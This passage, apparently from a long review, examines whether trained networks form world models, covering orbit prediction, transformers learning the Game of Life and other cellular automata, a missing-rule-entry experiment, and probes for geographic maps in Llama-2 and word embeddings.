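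Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found a related problem in a task similar to predicting orbits. They trained a transformer, also by regression, to predict the next view of two discs moving at constant speed. Probes could read the discs' positions and velocities from the activations, but editing the activations along the probes' directions did not move the discs correctly in the predicted view. Edits using a separate map, trained from the true state to the activations, did move them correctly. Brodjian and colleagues think the network mostly shifts and refines recent views without forming a single abstract record of where the discs are. Probes could likewise find ellipses in a network trained on orbits even if it predicts the next position some other way.

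### Is an ellipse a shortcut?

Liu and colleagues treat the Keplerian networks as curve-fitters that have in effect memorised the training distribution, and the Newtonian ones as having found the mechanism. This seems too harsh on the Keplerian networks. If one planet orbits one sun of known mass, its position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa, so the two descriptions contain the same information. The Keplerian transition rule is also simple. The ellipse stays fixed, and the planet moves along it so that the line to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A network that really worked this way would follow the true states and transitions, so it would have a faithful model of that world and not a shortcut.

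*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* takes a similar view of a system that predicts where Mars appears in the sky.

This 2026 paper concludes that the system builds a fairly accurate model of the orbits, but only because its designers gave it assumptions like Kepler's, including that the path is an ellipse.

The two descriptions give different predictions when something changes the orbit. Suppose a passing object pushes the planet halfway through a sequence. The planet moves onto a new ellipse, but most of the hundred positions in a long-context network's input still lie on the old one. A network that uses only two positions could predict accurately again as soon as both came after the push. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models do better in unfamiliar situations like this. Testing networks on pushed planets would be a good way to check this.

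*Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a physical world model should be able to handle such interventions, because different systems can look identical until someone acts on them. For instance, two planets of different mass can follow the same orbit, but the same push will deflect the lighter one more. Neither of Liu and colleagues' networks could predict this difference, because their training data contain no planetary masses.

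Liu and colleagues' Newtonian network is less general than its name suggests. Every orbit in its training data had the same sun, so it only had to learn how strongly that sun pulls at each point. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varies, and a network would need at least three positions to infer it from how sharply the path bends. Cutting the context to two positions would therefore make accurate prediction impossible on the original problem, and Liu and colleagues haven't shown that a slightly longer context would lead a network to encode the force there.

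The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* says that the correct law is "impossible to learn" without built-in assumptions such as smoothness and locality. The experiments support a weaker claim, because the original model, which had none of these assumptions, already encoded the force roughly. Adding the assumptions produced a precise encoding in a simple world with one sun.

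## Cellular automata: the exact rule or most of the cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at the same time. Every cell follows the same rule, which sets its next state based only on its current state and the states of nearby cells. The best-known example is the Game of Life, which John Conway introduced in 1970. Its cells are alive or dead, and each has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At the next step, a cell with exactly two live neighbours keeps its state, a cell with exactly three is alive, and any other cell is dead (Springer and Kenyon, 2020, *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*).

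Suppose a grid is empty except for three live cells in a horizontal row. The middle cell has two live neighbours, so it stays alive. Each end cell has only one, so it dies. The cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. Every other cell is dead and has at most two live neighbours, so it stays dead. The row has become a column, and the next update will turn it back.

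Networks trained on Othello games and taxi routes had to infer a hidden state from a list of moves. A cellular automaton's state is the grid itself, which the network receives in full, so we only need to test whether it has learned the transitions. For a known deterministic rule, one complete grid determines every later cell. A network has recovered the automaton only if it predicts all of those cells correctly from every starting grid.

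### Rare errors in the Game of Life

For *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained a 12-layer transformer on the Game of Life by next-token prediction. Each training sequence contained a random 32×32 board, written as a string of ones and zeros, followed by the board one step later. The boards wrapped around, so the left edge bordered the right edge and the top row bordered the bottom row. The network had to learn this geometry from 10,000 pairs of boards alone.

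The first board in each pair was random, so no network could predict it, and the training loss stayed well above zero. On the second board, the network got at least 99.9% of test tokens right after about 20 passes through the data. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) later reported that the same design predicted every cell correctly on 109 of 110 new boards.

Berkovich and Buehler also ran the network as a simulator, feeding each predicted board back in as the next input. On three of the ten test boards, the simulation eventually diverged from the true game, twice because of a single wrong cell and once because of two. A wrong cell changes its neighbours' counts, so the errors spread across the board. An error on one board in 110 is rare, but a 250-step simulation requires 250 correct boards. They conclude that the network approximates the Game of Life extremely well without exactly reproducing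 it.

Accuracy depended heavily on the starting boards used in training. Another version of the network trained only on boards where each cell was alive with probability one half. It scored above 99.5% on boards with at least 40% live cells, but below 80% on some boards with 10% to 30%. For comparison, predicting that every cell will be dead scores about 79% on a random board with 20% live cells. Training on boards of every density, from empty to full, nearly eliminated the errors, although this network, unlike the half-density one, also trained with a random 15% of earlier tokens hidden.

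Berkovich and Buehler suspect that the first network rarely encountered births, which require a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours, but births occur at about 11% of the cells on half-full boards. Sparse boards differ more from half-full ones in the share of cells with at most one live neighbour, which is about half when 20% of cells are live and 3.5% when half are. The network may therefore have learned a rule that worked for crowded neighbourhoods and failed on sparse ones.

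### Scoring whole rollouts

Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, use a much stricter score than the share of correct cells. A network receives eight frames of an 8×8 grid and predicts the next eight, and the rollout counts only if all 512 predicted cells are correct. If each cell is right with probability 0.999 and errors are independent, the share of rollouts with at least one error is

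$$1-0.999^{512}\approx 0.40.$$

This calculation doesn't depend on how errors spread, because the first error already spoils the rollout.

Guo and Liu retrained several earlier designs on their own task, in which a network must continue an automaton whose rule it has never encountered. In the best of three runs, LifeGPT got 99.99% of cells right one step ahead and completed 95.0% of rollouts, as the formula predicts. The other two runs got about 99.8% of cells right and completed only 51.0% and 46.8% of rollouts.

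A network can get more cells right than another and still complete fewer rollouts. One of the retrained designs comes from *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024). In two of three runs, it got about 98% of cells right but completed only 4.1% of rollouts. A convolutional network, which processes each cell together with its neighbours, got only 96.3% of cells right but completed 18.9% of rollouts. The convolutional network must have handled some automata almost perfectly and others badly, because if its errors had been independent, it would have completed fewer than one rollout in 100 million.

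A network that ignores the observed frames also completes 4.1% of rollouts, presumably because some rules soon lead to a uniform grid. By this score, Burtsev's design is no better than a network that has learned nothing about the rule that generated the frames.

### Inferring a rule from eight frames

In Guo and Liu's automata, a cell's next state depends on its own state and its number of live neighbours, from zero to eight. They call this combination the cell's situation. There are 18 situations, so a rule is a table with 18 rows, each containing alive or dead, and there are

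$$2^{18}=262{,}144$$

possible rules, including the Game of Life. Guo and Liu used half the rules for training and held out the other half. They tested networks at four levels:

- **Known rule:** the network trains and is tested on the Game of Life alone.
- **Seen rules:** the test uses new grids under rules from the training half.
- **Unseen rules:** the test uses held-out rules, so the network must infer each rule from the eight frames.
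- **Withheld evidence:** the network must predict the outcome of a situation that never occurs in the eight frames.

Without a filter, a third of the sequences would require a row of the table that the observed frames never show, so no network could determine the answer. Guo and Liu therefore removed such sequences at every level except the last. At that level, they chose rules in which a live cell and a dead cell with the same number of live neighbours always have opposite outcomes if that number is three or four. A network that has learned this during training can find the outcome for the opposite cell state in the frames and reverse it.

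Their standard transformer used next-token training. It read 16 frames as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, one per cell, with a learned vector for each position. The table shows the percentage of rollouts that were entirely correct, averaged over three runs:

| Transformer | Known rule | Seen rules | Unseen rules | Unseen rules, each run | Withheld evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 0.17 million parameters | 100 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 17.8, 28.6, 31.2 | 5.3 |
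| 4 layers, 0.93 million | 100 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 92.6, 76.4, 87.8 | 78.6 |
| 6 layers, 2.9 million | 100 | 39.5 | 37.3 | 49.0, 4.1, 58.9 | 43.1 |
| 8 layers, 6.6 million | 100 | 54.1 | 52.7 | 4.1, 84.7, 69.2 | 0.2 |

All four model sizes completed all 512 test rollouts in each of the three runs, so next-token training was enough for the Game of Life. LifeGPT's occasional errors seem to come from its harder conditions, not from a general inability of next-token predictors to learn the rule exactly. Its boards had 16 times as many cells, it trained on only 10,000 pairs, and its simulations ran for far more than eight steps.

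The transformers learned a general procedure for inferring rules, but it often got at least one of the 512 cells wrong. They were hardly better on rules they had seen than on unseen ones, so they weren't looking up memorised rules.

The drop beyond four layers is partly due to chance. At each of the two largest sizes, one of the three runs stayed at 4.1%, the score for ignoring the observed frames. A run either rose above this score within its first 18,000 training steps or never did, even after 200,000. The same eight-layer network with the same random seed rose above it in one run but not in another. The best eight-layer run reached 84.7%, close to the four-layer average, and a six-layer run that trained five times as long reached 88.3%. With so few runs, the results show that larger networks were less reliable to train, but not that they were less able to represent the procedure.

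### Which tokens are neighbours

Writing a grid as one long sequence separates neighbouring cells. In a row-by-row sequence on an 8×8 grid, the left neighbour of a cell in the previous frame is usually 65 tokens back. For a cell in the leftmost column, the left neighbour wraps around to the opposite edge and is 57 tokens back. A transformer has to learn which distance applies to each cell.

A learned vector for each position makes this possible, because the network can treat the leftmost column differently. Many language models instead use rotary positions, which rotate the vectors that attention compares, so that attention receives only the distance between two tokens. With rotary positions, Guo and Liu's two-layer transformer completed 39.1% of Game of Life rollouts. About 95% of its errors fell on the 28 border cells, which make up 44% of the grid. Rotating the vectors separately by row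 and by column gave the network two-dimensional positions with no extra parameters, and it then completed 100% of rollouts.

This gain corrects a weakness introduced by the rotary encoding, since the transformers with learned positions had no trouble with the Game of Life. The benefit was less consistent on unseen rules. Switching from one-dimensional to two-dimensional positions raised the four-layer rotary transformer from 82.6% to 99.3%, but the two-layer one went from 17.2% to 15.8%. Guo and Liu say they haven't established a robust improvement on unseen rules.

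### Binding a situation to its outcome

To continue an automaton with an unknown rule, a network can identify a cell's current situation, find an earlier cell in the same situation, and copy what that cell became one frame later. This is difficult because the situation and its outcome are in different frames, about 64 tokens apart.

Language models solve a simpler version of this problem with induction heads. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again. At the position of B, one attention head has stored that A came before it. When A reappears, a head in a later layer attends to that position and predicts B again. In an automaton, A is the states of a cell and its neighbors, which are spread over nine tokens, and B is the cell's state in the next frame.

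Guo and Liu made this easier by adding to each token the 3×3 neighbourhood of its cell in the previous frame. Each token then held an outcome together with the situation that produced it. For the two-layer transformer this took only 704 extra parameters, and the share of correct rollouts on unseen rules rose from 25.8% to 99.9%. The table shows how the gain depended on the position encoding:

| Positions | 2 layers, plain | 2 layers, with neighbourhood | 4 layers, plain | 4 layers, with neighbourhood |
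|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector per position | 25.8 | 99.9 | 85.6 | 99.9 |
| One-dimensional rotary | 17.2 | 30.4 | 82.6 | 99.9 |
| Two-dimensional rotary | 15.8 | 44.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| None | 4.1 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 8.2 |

The extra neighbourhood was not enough without position information, and at two layers only the learned vectors gave near-perfect results. The four-layer transformer with two-dimensional positions did about as well without the neighbourhood, which suggests it had learned to pair situations with outcomes on its own.

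The added neighbourhood pairs a situation with its outcome, but it also shows the network which cells are neighbours. Guo and Liu separated these two effects in a further experiment, using attention models that predict a whole frame at a time instead of the next token. All the models had access to each cell's spatial neighbourhood, but some built their memory from single frames and others from two or three adjacent frames. The single-frame model completed 87.9% of rollouts with learned positions and 15.6% without positions. Every version that spanned adjacent frames completed at least 99.8%, with or without positions. This is good evidence that pairing a situation with its outcome matters separately from information about which cells are neighbours.

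A special-purpose model with the pairing built in completed every rollout on unseen rules with only 2,625 parameters, while the standard eight-layer transformer completed about half with 6.6 million. This shows that the task needs little computation, but not that next-token training would find that computation, because the small model's designers had already decided what it should store together.

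When the frames lacked the evidence, pairing alone was less effective because there was no matching precedent to copy. The small model completed 42.2% of those rollouts. It reached 99.5% after Guo and Liu let it read its memory four times in succession and gave extra weight in training to the cells that needed the partner situation. Adding the neighbourhood raised the standard four-layer transformer from 78.6% to 97.2%. For all these models, Guo and Liu made sequences with withheld evidence 10% of the training data, whereas such sequences naturally occur about twice in 10,000.

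The convolutional and diffusion models, which were not trained to predict the next token, had related problems. The convolutional network processed neighbourhoods by design and learned the Game of Life exactly, but it completed only 18.9% of rollouts on unseen rules. A version that processed two adjacent frames together completed 99.7%. The standard diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines all eight future frames together, completed none. In a deeper diffusion model trained on the Game of Life, finishing each frame before starting the next raised the score from 42.2% to 99.9% without changing the trained parameters.

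### Gathering and matching inside a transformer

*Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a two-layer transformer can learn the whole search for precedents by next-token prediction, with learned positions and no added neighbourhoods. In the paper's account, each token in the first layer gathers the states of the relevant cells in the previous frame, and the second layer matches that pattern against earlier ones and copies what followed them.

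In a one-dimensional automaton where a cell depends on itself and one neighbour on each side, each token must gather the previous states of four cells, at offsets −1, 0, 1 and 2. It needs the states at offsets −1, 0 and 1 to serve as a precedent for later predictions, and those at offsets 0, 1 and 2 to predict the next cell in the row.

Kazemian and colleagues also trained networks on random rules, where a pattern fixes only the probability of each next state. The best prediction then comes from counting. If a pattern $c$ has occurred $n_c$ times and state $y$ followed it $n_{c,y}$ times, the probability of $y$ is

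$$\hat P(y\mid c)=\frac{n_{c,y}+\alpha}{n_c+V\alpha},$$

where $V$ is the number of possible states and $\alpha$ reflects how the researchers drew the rules. In their experiments $\alpha$ was 1. With two states, a pattern that has occurred four times and led to a live cell three times gives a probability of 4/6. Attention can produce such counts naturally, because a head that attends equally to all matching precedents averages their outcomes.

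The trained networks came very close to this ideal on random rules. They got 99.99% to 100.00% of cells right on deterministic rules absent from training, even when continuing from their own predictions. The tests covered one-dimensional automata with two or three states, and two-dimensional ones where a cell's next state depends on its current state and those of the four cells that share an edge with it.

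The networks' internals also fit the account. A linear probe could recover the gathered pattern after the first layer and the predicted probabilities after the second. Accuracy fell when Kazemian and colleagues blocked attention to the cells that the first layer should gather, or to the precedents that the second should match, but blocking the same number of random cells had little effect. This shows that the network depends on those cells, but not that it combines them exactly as the theory describes.

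Guo and Liu's two-layer transformer completed only a quarter of its rollouts on unseen rules, so the two studies seem to conflict. The difference in scoring can't explain this, because a per-cell accuracy of 99.99% would give about 95% correct rollouts over 512 cells if errors were independent. The difference between the tasks may explain more. Kazemian and colleagues made sure that every possible pattern appeared in the observed frames, and their networks could match patterns cell by cell. In Guo and Liu's automata, a 3×3 neighbourhood has 512 possible patterns, but the eight frames contain only 448 transitions. The current pattern is often missing from those frames, so the network has to count live neighbours and match the counts. Training a single architecture on both tasks would test this explanation.

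### Several steps at once

Burtsev had studied unseen rules two years earlier, in one-dimensional automata with 20 cells. Each cell's next state depended on five cells, including itself, so a rule had 32 entries and about 4.3 billion rules were possible. The network received ten successive rows and filled in all the cells of a later row at once, with attention in both directions, so this was not next-token training.

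On rules absent from training, the network got 96% of the cells in the next row right. If errors were independent, it would get all 20 cells right less than half the time. Some errors may have been unavoidable, because ten rows don't always reveal every entry of the rule.

Accuracy fell to 80% when the network had to skip one row and predict the row after it, and below 75% when it had to skip two or three. Burtsev tried several changes to the training:

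| Training target | Skipping one row | Skipping two or three rows |
|---|---|---|
| The later row only | 80% | below 75% |
| The next four rows together | 95% | about 75% |
| The later row and the rule | 91% | about 85% |

Making the network output the rule seems to have helped it represent the rule in a form it could apply repeatedly. But having the rule was not enough to predict later rows reliably. When Burtsev supplied it in the input, the network was nearly perfect for the next two rows but only about 75% accurate beyond them.

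The main limit appears to be depth. With the four-row target, the network needed two layers to predict the next row accurately, four layers to predict two rows ahead, seven for three and ten for four. Many researchers conjecture that for most cellular automata, finding a distant state requires computing the states in between. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many of these steps it can carry out before answering.

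Writing out the intermediate rows avoids this problem, because the network can then read each completed row as input. All of Burtsev's networks were more accurate when they generated the rows one at a time than when they jumped ahead. An error in a long jump is therefore weak evidence that a network has the wrong rule, since it may have the right rule but too few layers to apply it.

### A missing entry in the rule

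In all these experiments, a network could observe the outcome of every situation at some point in training. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, asks whether a transformer can learn a rule entry whose outcome is never given directly in training. The main experiment used the XOR rule, also called Rule 150, a one-dimensional automaton in which a cell is alive at the next step if an odd number of the three cells centred on it are alive.

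The rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by omitting the training loss wherever its pattern occurred. Changing any single cell in a pattern reverses the outcome, so guessing from the most similar known patterns always gives the wrong answer. For example, suppose the hidden pattern is 010, whose correct outcome is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell are 110, 000 and 011, and all of them lead to 0.

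Giving more distant patterns a vote doesn't help. Three patterns differ from the hidden one in two cells and have the same outcome, and one differs in all three and has the opposite outcome. If a pattern at distance $d$ has a voting weight of $w_d$, the net vote for the correct answer is

$$-3w_1+3w_2-w_3.$$

A similarity-based method gives closer patterns at least as much weight as more distant ones, so $w_1\ge w_2\ge w_3\ge 0$ and this total cannot be positive. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests.

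The missing information comes from later steps. Gray trained a two-layer transformer to predict four successive rows, feeding each prediction back in as the input for the next. A wrong guess at the hidden entry then causes errors that the loss does count, as with a row of seven cells that has one live cell in the middle:

| Step | True row | Row if the network always guesses 0 for 010 |
|---|---|---|
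| 0 | 0001000 | 0001000 |
| 1 | 0011100 | 0010100 |
| 2 | 0101010 | 0100010 |

At step 1 the wrong guess affects only the middle cell, and the loss excludes that error. At step 2 the middle cell is wrong again, but the loss includes this error because the cell's true neighbourhood at step 1 is 111, which is not hidden. The network can remove the error by changing its guess for 010.

With a single step there is no such trail. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that one step never determines the hidden outcomes, while two steps always do. The experiment without later steps used a different automaton, Rule D, which has a five-cell neighbourhood and 32 entries, eight of them hidden. These are the results for both rules:

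| Rule | Training | Successful runs | Average accuracy on hidden entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule D | four steps, feeding back probabilities | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Rule D | four steps, feeding back rounded predictions | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Rule D | one step | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |
| XOR | four steps, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
| XOR | four steps, 220 passes | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |

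All ten one-step runs failed because nothing in their training depended on the hidden outcomes, not because of a weakness in the transformer. They averaged 63.1%, close to the 62.5% a network would score by always giving the most common hidden outcome.

Feeding back probabilities worked better than feeding back rounded zeros and ones because small changes in an early guess then produce small changes in the later loss, which training can follow. Probabilities weren't strictly necessary, though, since training with rounded predictions on another automaton succeeded in 16 of 80 runs, including 10 of the 60 where the nearest examples pointed to the wrong answer.

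The XOR results were much less reliable than those for Rule D. Gray did 60 longer runs, ten for each of the six hidden patterns for which every shorter run had failed. All ten runs succeeded for four of these patterns, but only three succeeded for 000 and four for 111. Gray suggests that a hidden entry is easier to learn when more visible entries constrain it, and Rule D has 24 visible entries while XOR has seven. For two fully successful XOR networks, Gray fitted a formula to the outputs and confirmed that the networks computed XOR on all eight patterns.

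The result refutes the claim that transformers can only predict by similarity to their training examples. It is weaker evidence about next-token training, because Gray's network filled in every cell of a row in parallel and learned from the consequences of its own predictions. Ordinary next-token training supplies the true earlier tokens, so a wrong guess never enters later inputs. With the true row in place, the later predictions no longer depend on the hidden entry, and learning it does not reduce the loss on them.

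Gray's other experiment did use next-token training, on arithmetic puzzles instead of automata. Each puzzle combined two of seven operations on whole numbers, such as XOR or a shift of the binary digits. The network had to identify both operations from an example, apply them to a new number and write out the steps. Gray left each of the 49 ordered pairs of operations out of training in turn and tested the network on the missing pair. On average it solved 41.8% of these puzzles, compared with 4.3% for the best method based on similarity. Leaving out the intermediate values roughly halved its accuracy on the four pairs Gray examined closely.

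This is a weaker kind of novelty than the missing XOR entry, because the network had trained on each operation in other pairs and only the combination was new. The training data also contained nearly everything needed to solve the puzzles. On the seven missing pairs for which Gray lists results, a program that worked out a table for each operation from the same data and then tried every pair solved at least 99% of the puzzles, while the transformer solved between 12% and 73%.

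## Maps of cities: from text and from geometric tasks

Cities have true coordinates, so researchers can check whether a language model has learned them. People don't write about cities by applying a rule to a map, so ordinary text has no update rule for a network to recover. A map of locations is only part of a world model, because it leaves out how anything changes. It is still a useful case, because the network learned from human text instead of games or simulations.

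### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected three datasets of place names, covering the world (39,585 places), the United States (29,997) and New York City (19,838). Three more datasets covered time, with 37,539 historical figures and their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books, and 28,389 newspaper headlines.

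They ran each name through the model and saved the activations at its last token. Let $A$ be the matrix of these activations, with one row per place, and $Y$ the true latitudes and longitudes. The probe was a ridge regression, which finds the weights $W$ that minimise

$$\lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the probe's error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of inputs to memorise its training places. These are the $R^2$ scores on names that the probe had not seen:

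| Dataset | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A probe with a hidden layer did only slightly better, reaching 0.926 on the world map with the largest model. An $R^2$ of 0.911 still leaves a typical error of about 30% of the standard deviation of the coordinates, so the map is fairly imprecise.

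### Countries or coordinates

A good probe score doesn't show that Llama-2 represents where countries lie relative to one another. Suppose the model only represents which country a place is in, using a separate direction for each country. The probe could still score well by learning from its training places where each country is, then putting every place at the centre of its country.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Chance would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error averaged 0.071 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it hadn't. The probe usually put an omitted country in roughly the right direction but in the wrong place.

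They call this weak evidence that the model represents more than country membership. Broader categories, such as continents, could also produce this result. The result was much worse within New York, where leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance.

The probes transferred well between kinds of place. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole category out of the world data used to train the probes, the error for that category rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. The model therefore seems to represent the locations of cities, landmarks and buildings along similar directions.

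### Larger models and sharper maps

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the world probe on many smaller models. They covered six families that predict the next token, including GPT-2 and Pythia, and several that fill in missing words. Even tiny models yielded a recognisable map, and $R^2$ rose steadily with size in each family. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times as large, so size wasn't the only factor.

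Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more features to use. Godey and colleagues checked whether this affected the scores by joining each vector to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. But a copy gives a linear probe no new information, so this check can't rule out an effect of vector length. A better check would compress every model's activations to the same length before fitting the probe.

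The maps were most accurate around the latitudes of Europe and North America. Errors tended to be smaller in countries whose names appeared more often in the training text, but had no clear relation to a place's population. Larger Pythia models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal across countries, as measured by the Gini coefficient. The coefficient compares errors in relative terms, so a larger model can be more accurate everywhere and still score as more biased.

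### Does the model use its map?

Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that track location and switched them off. In the smallest Llama-2 model, switching off one such neuron most hurt predictions of the word "Europe", for instance in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Switching off another most hurt predictions of climate classifications. The model evidently uses information related to location, but these predictions require only a continent or a climate, so the results don't show that it uses coordinates.

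In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited GPT-Neo's internal representation of a city's location. They gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model the city's name followed by "is located in the country of", then adjusted the activations at the name to make a probe's reading of the location more or less accurate. Improving the reading raised the model's accuracy at predicting the next word by only 0.2 percentage points, while worsening it lowered that accuracy by 50 points, to almost zero.

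*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, uses this experiment as an example of how to test whether a match between activations and the real world matters to a model's performance. The large drop is hard to interpret, though, because pushing a vector away from the right answer 80 times could ruin the prediction for reasons unrelated to geography.

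A more specific edit had a weaker effect. Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activations towards the location of Buenos Aires and passed them to a separate classifier that guesses a city's country. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and its neighbours fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. The evidence that language models use their maps of the world is much weaker than the evidence for the taxi network, where moving the position code redirected the taxi in 93% of test scenes.

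### A map from word counts

A model may not need any understanding of geography to form such a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives maps from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The paper studies word embeddings, a much simpler kind of model that gives each word the same vector in every context.

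In a hypothetical world, five towns are equally spaced along a road, and writers mention neighbouring towns together more often than distant ones.

First, count how often each pair of towns occurs together. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding towns $i$ and $j$ near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of each alone, the excess over chance is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

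Second, assume that this excess depends only on the distance between the towns. For the example, let it halve with every step along the road:

$$M_{ij}=2^{-|i-j|}.$$

Neighbours then occur together 1.67 times as often as chance predicts, and towns at opposite ends 1.06 times as often.

Third, train the embedding. Methods such as word2vec approximately choose a vector $w_i$ for each word so that

$$w_i\cdot w_j\approx M_{ij}.$$

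The dot products determine the arrangement of the vectors up to rotation and reflection. The dot products depend only on distances, so the arrangement does too.

Fourth, subtract the average vector and find the directions in which the remaining vectors vary most. These come from the eigenvectors of the centred matrix $M$. For the five towns, the coordinates along the first two directions are:

| Town | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
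|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | −0.62 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Second direction | 0.43 | −0.15 | −0.56 | −0.15 | 0.43 |

The embedding was given no positions or distances, but its first direction puts the towns in the right order, although the outer ones are too close together. A linear probe using only the coordinate along this direction would recover the towns' positions with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The second direction separates the ends of the road from the middle, so plotting both gives a horseshoe.

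With many towns, each direction becomes a wave along the road. The longest waves come first because they account for most of the variation, and shorter ones add detail. A linear probe can approximate a town's position by adding these waves, as in a Fourier series. Karkada and colleagues prove that with $r$ directions, the probe's squared error can shrink at least as fast as about $1/r$ on a line and $1/\sqrt r$ on a two-dimensional map. If the road forms a loop, the two longest waves place the towns on a circle, as happens with the months of the year in language models.

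Real places aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the waves numerically for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance. The strongest patterns varied slowly across the country. Similar patterns appeared in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They judged this match by eye, after discarding Gemma's strongest pattern, which mainly distinguished states with two-token names like New York.

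### Removing the counts that matter

Deleting the co-occurrences between places should destroy a map that comes from them. Karkada and colleagues ran this test on months instead. They took the co-occurrence table for the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia and set the excess co-occurrence for every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. They left "May" out when finding the circle because it is also a common verb.

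The circle survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near December than near August, and "beach" appears more often near August. A 1,000-dimensional embedding can't reproduce all 625 million entries of the table, so it keeps the broad patterns that affect many words, including the season. Zeroing 144 entries barely changes that seasonal pattern.

A smaller version of the test supports this explanation. With only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, and still no information from pairs of months, the embedding recovered the order of the months. It did not recover the order when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

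The same argument should work for places, since food, languages, plants and weather all vary by region. But Karkada and colleagues ran the removal test only on months, and they edited a table of counts for word embeddings rather than retraining a language model on text without those pairs. The test therefore shows that indirect associations alone can produce this geometry, but not how much of a language model's map comes from them.

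### Surface statistics and world models

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their maps as evidence that language models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by running the same kind of probe on the same places and historical figures, but with word embeddings instead of Llama-2, averaging the vectors for the words in each name. The probes predicted coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57, well below Llama-2's scores but far above zero.

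Averaging the word vectors in a name loses a lot of information, such as which of two towns called Springfield is meant. So Barenholtz also tried embeddings with one vector for each Wikipedia article. These matched Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 on years of death. Much of the language models' advantage over averaged word vectors therefore seems to come from identifying which place or person a name refers to.

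The rest of their advantage came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every representation, including those of the language models, ordered places within a country poorly. This makes the earlier worry about country membership more serious. Llama-2 scored 0.80 to 0.86 on places within the United States, but a probe could do well there by sorting places into states, and Barenholtz did not test that dataset.

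These results undermine the contrast between surface statistics and a world model, at least for static facts. Counts of word pairs are very superficial statistics, yet a compact summary of them forms a rough map, because the real distances between places influenced what people wrote. The map in Llama-2 may come from such statistics and still match real geography, so finding it with a probe doesn't show whether the model learned anything beyond word associations.

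Testing what a model can do with its map is more informative. A table of word vectors can't calculate the angle between three cities, or locate a new city from a few measurements and then use that location to answer other questions. These abilities are hard to test in a model trained on text, because text mentions so many facts about each city, so a network trained only on geometry problems is easier to study.

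### Seven tasks on one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built such a test from the coordinates of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 people, placing them on a flat map and naming each with a random number. A typical training sequence was `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which gives the distance between two cities. Six-layer transformers learned to predict these sequences one character at a time and never received the coordinates.

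Park trained one model on each of seven tasks, with a million examples per task. The last column describes how the cities were arranged in the main directions of each model's activations:

| Task | Answer | Arrangement of cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | number | threads |
| Area of a triangle | number | arcs |
| Angle formed by three cities | degrees | two-dimensional sheet |
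| Compass direction from one city to another | one of eight | separate clusters |
| Whether a city lies inside the area enclosed by others | true or false | diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter of a polygon | number | often a sheet |
| Whether two line segments cross | true or false | failed to learn |

A linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly from the six models that learned their task. These models arranged the cities very differently internally, even though their probe scores were similar. The arrangements formed within about the first 15% of training and then hardly changed while accuracy kept improving.

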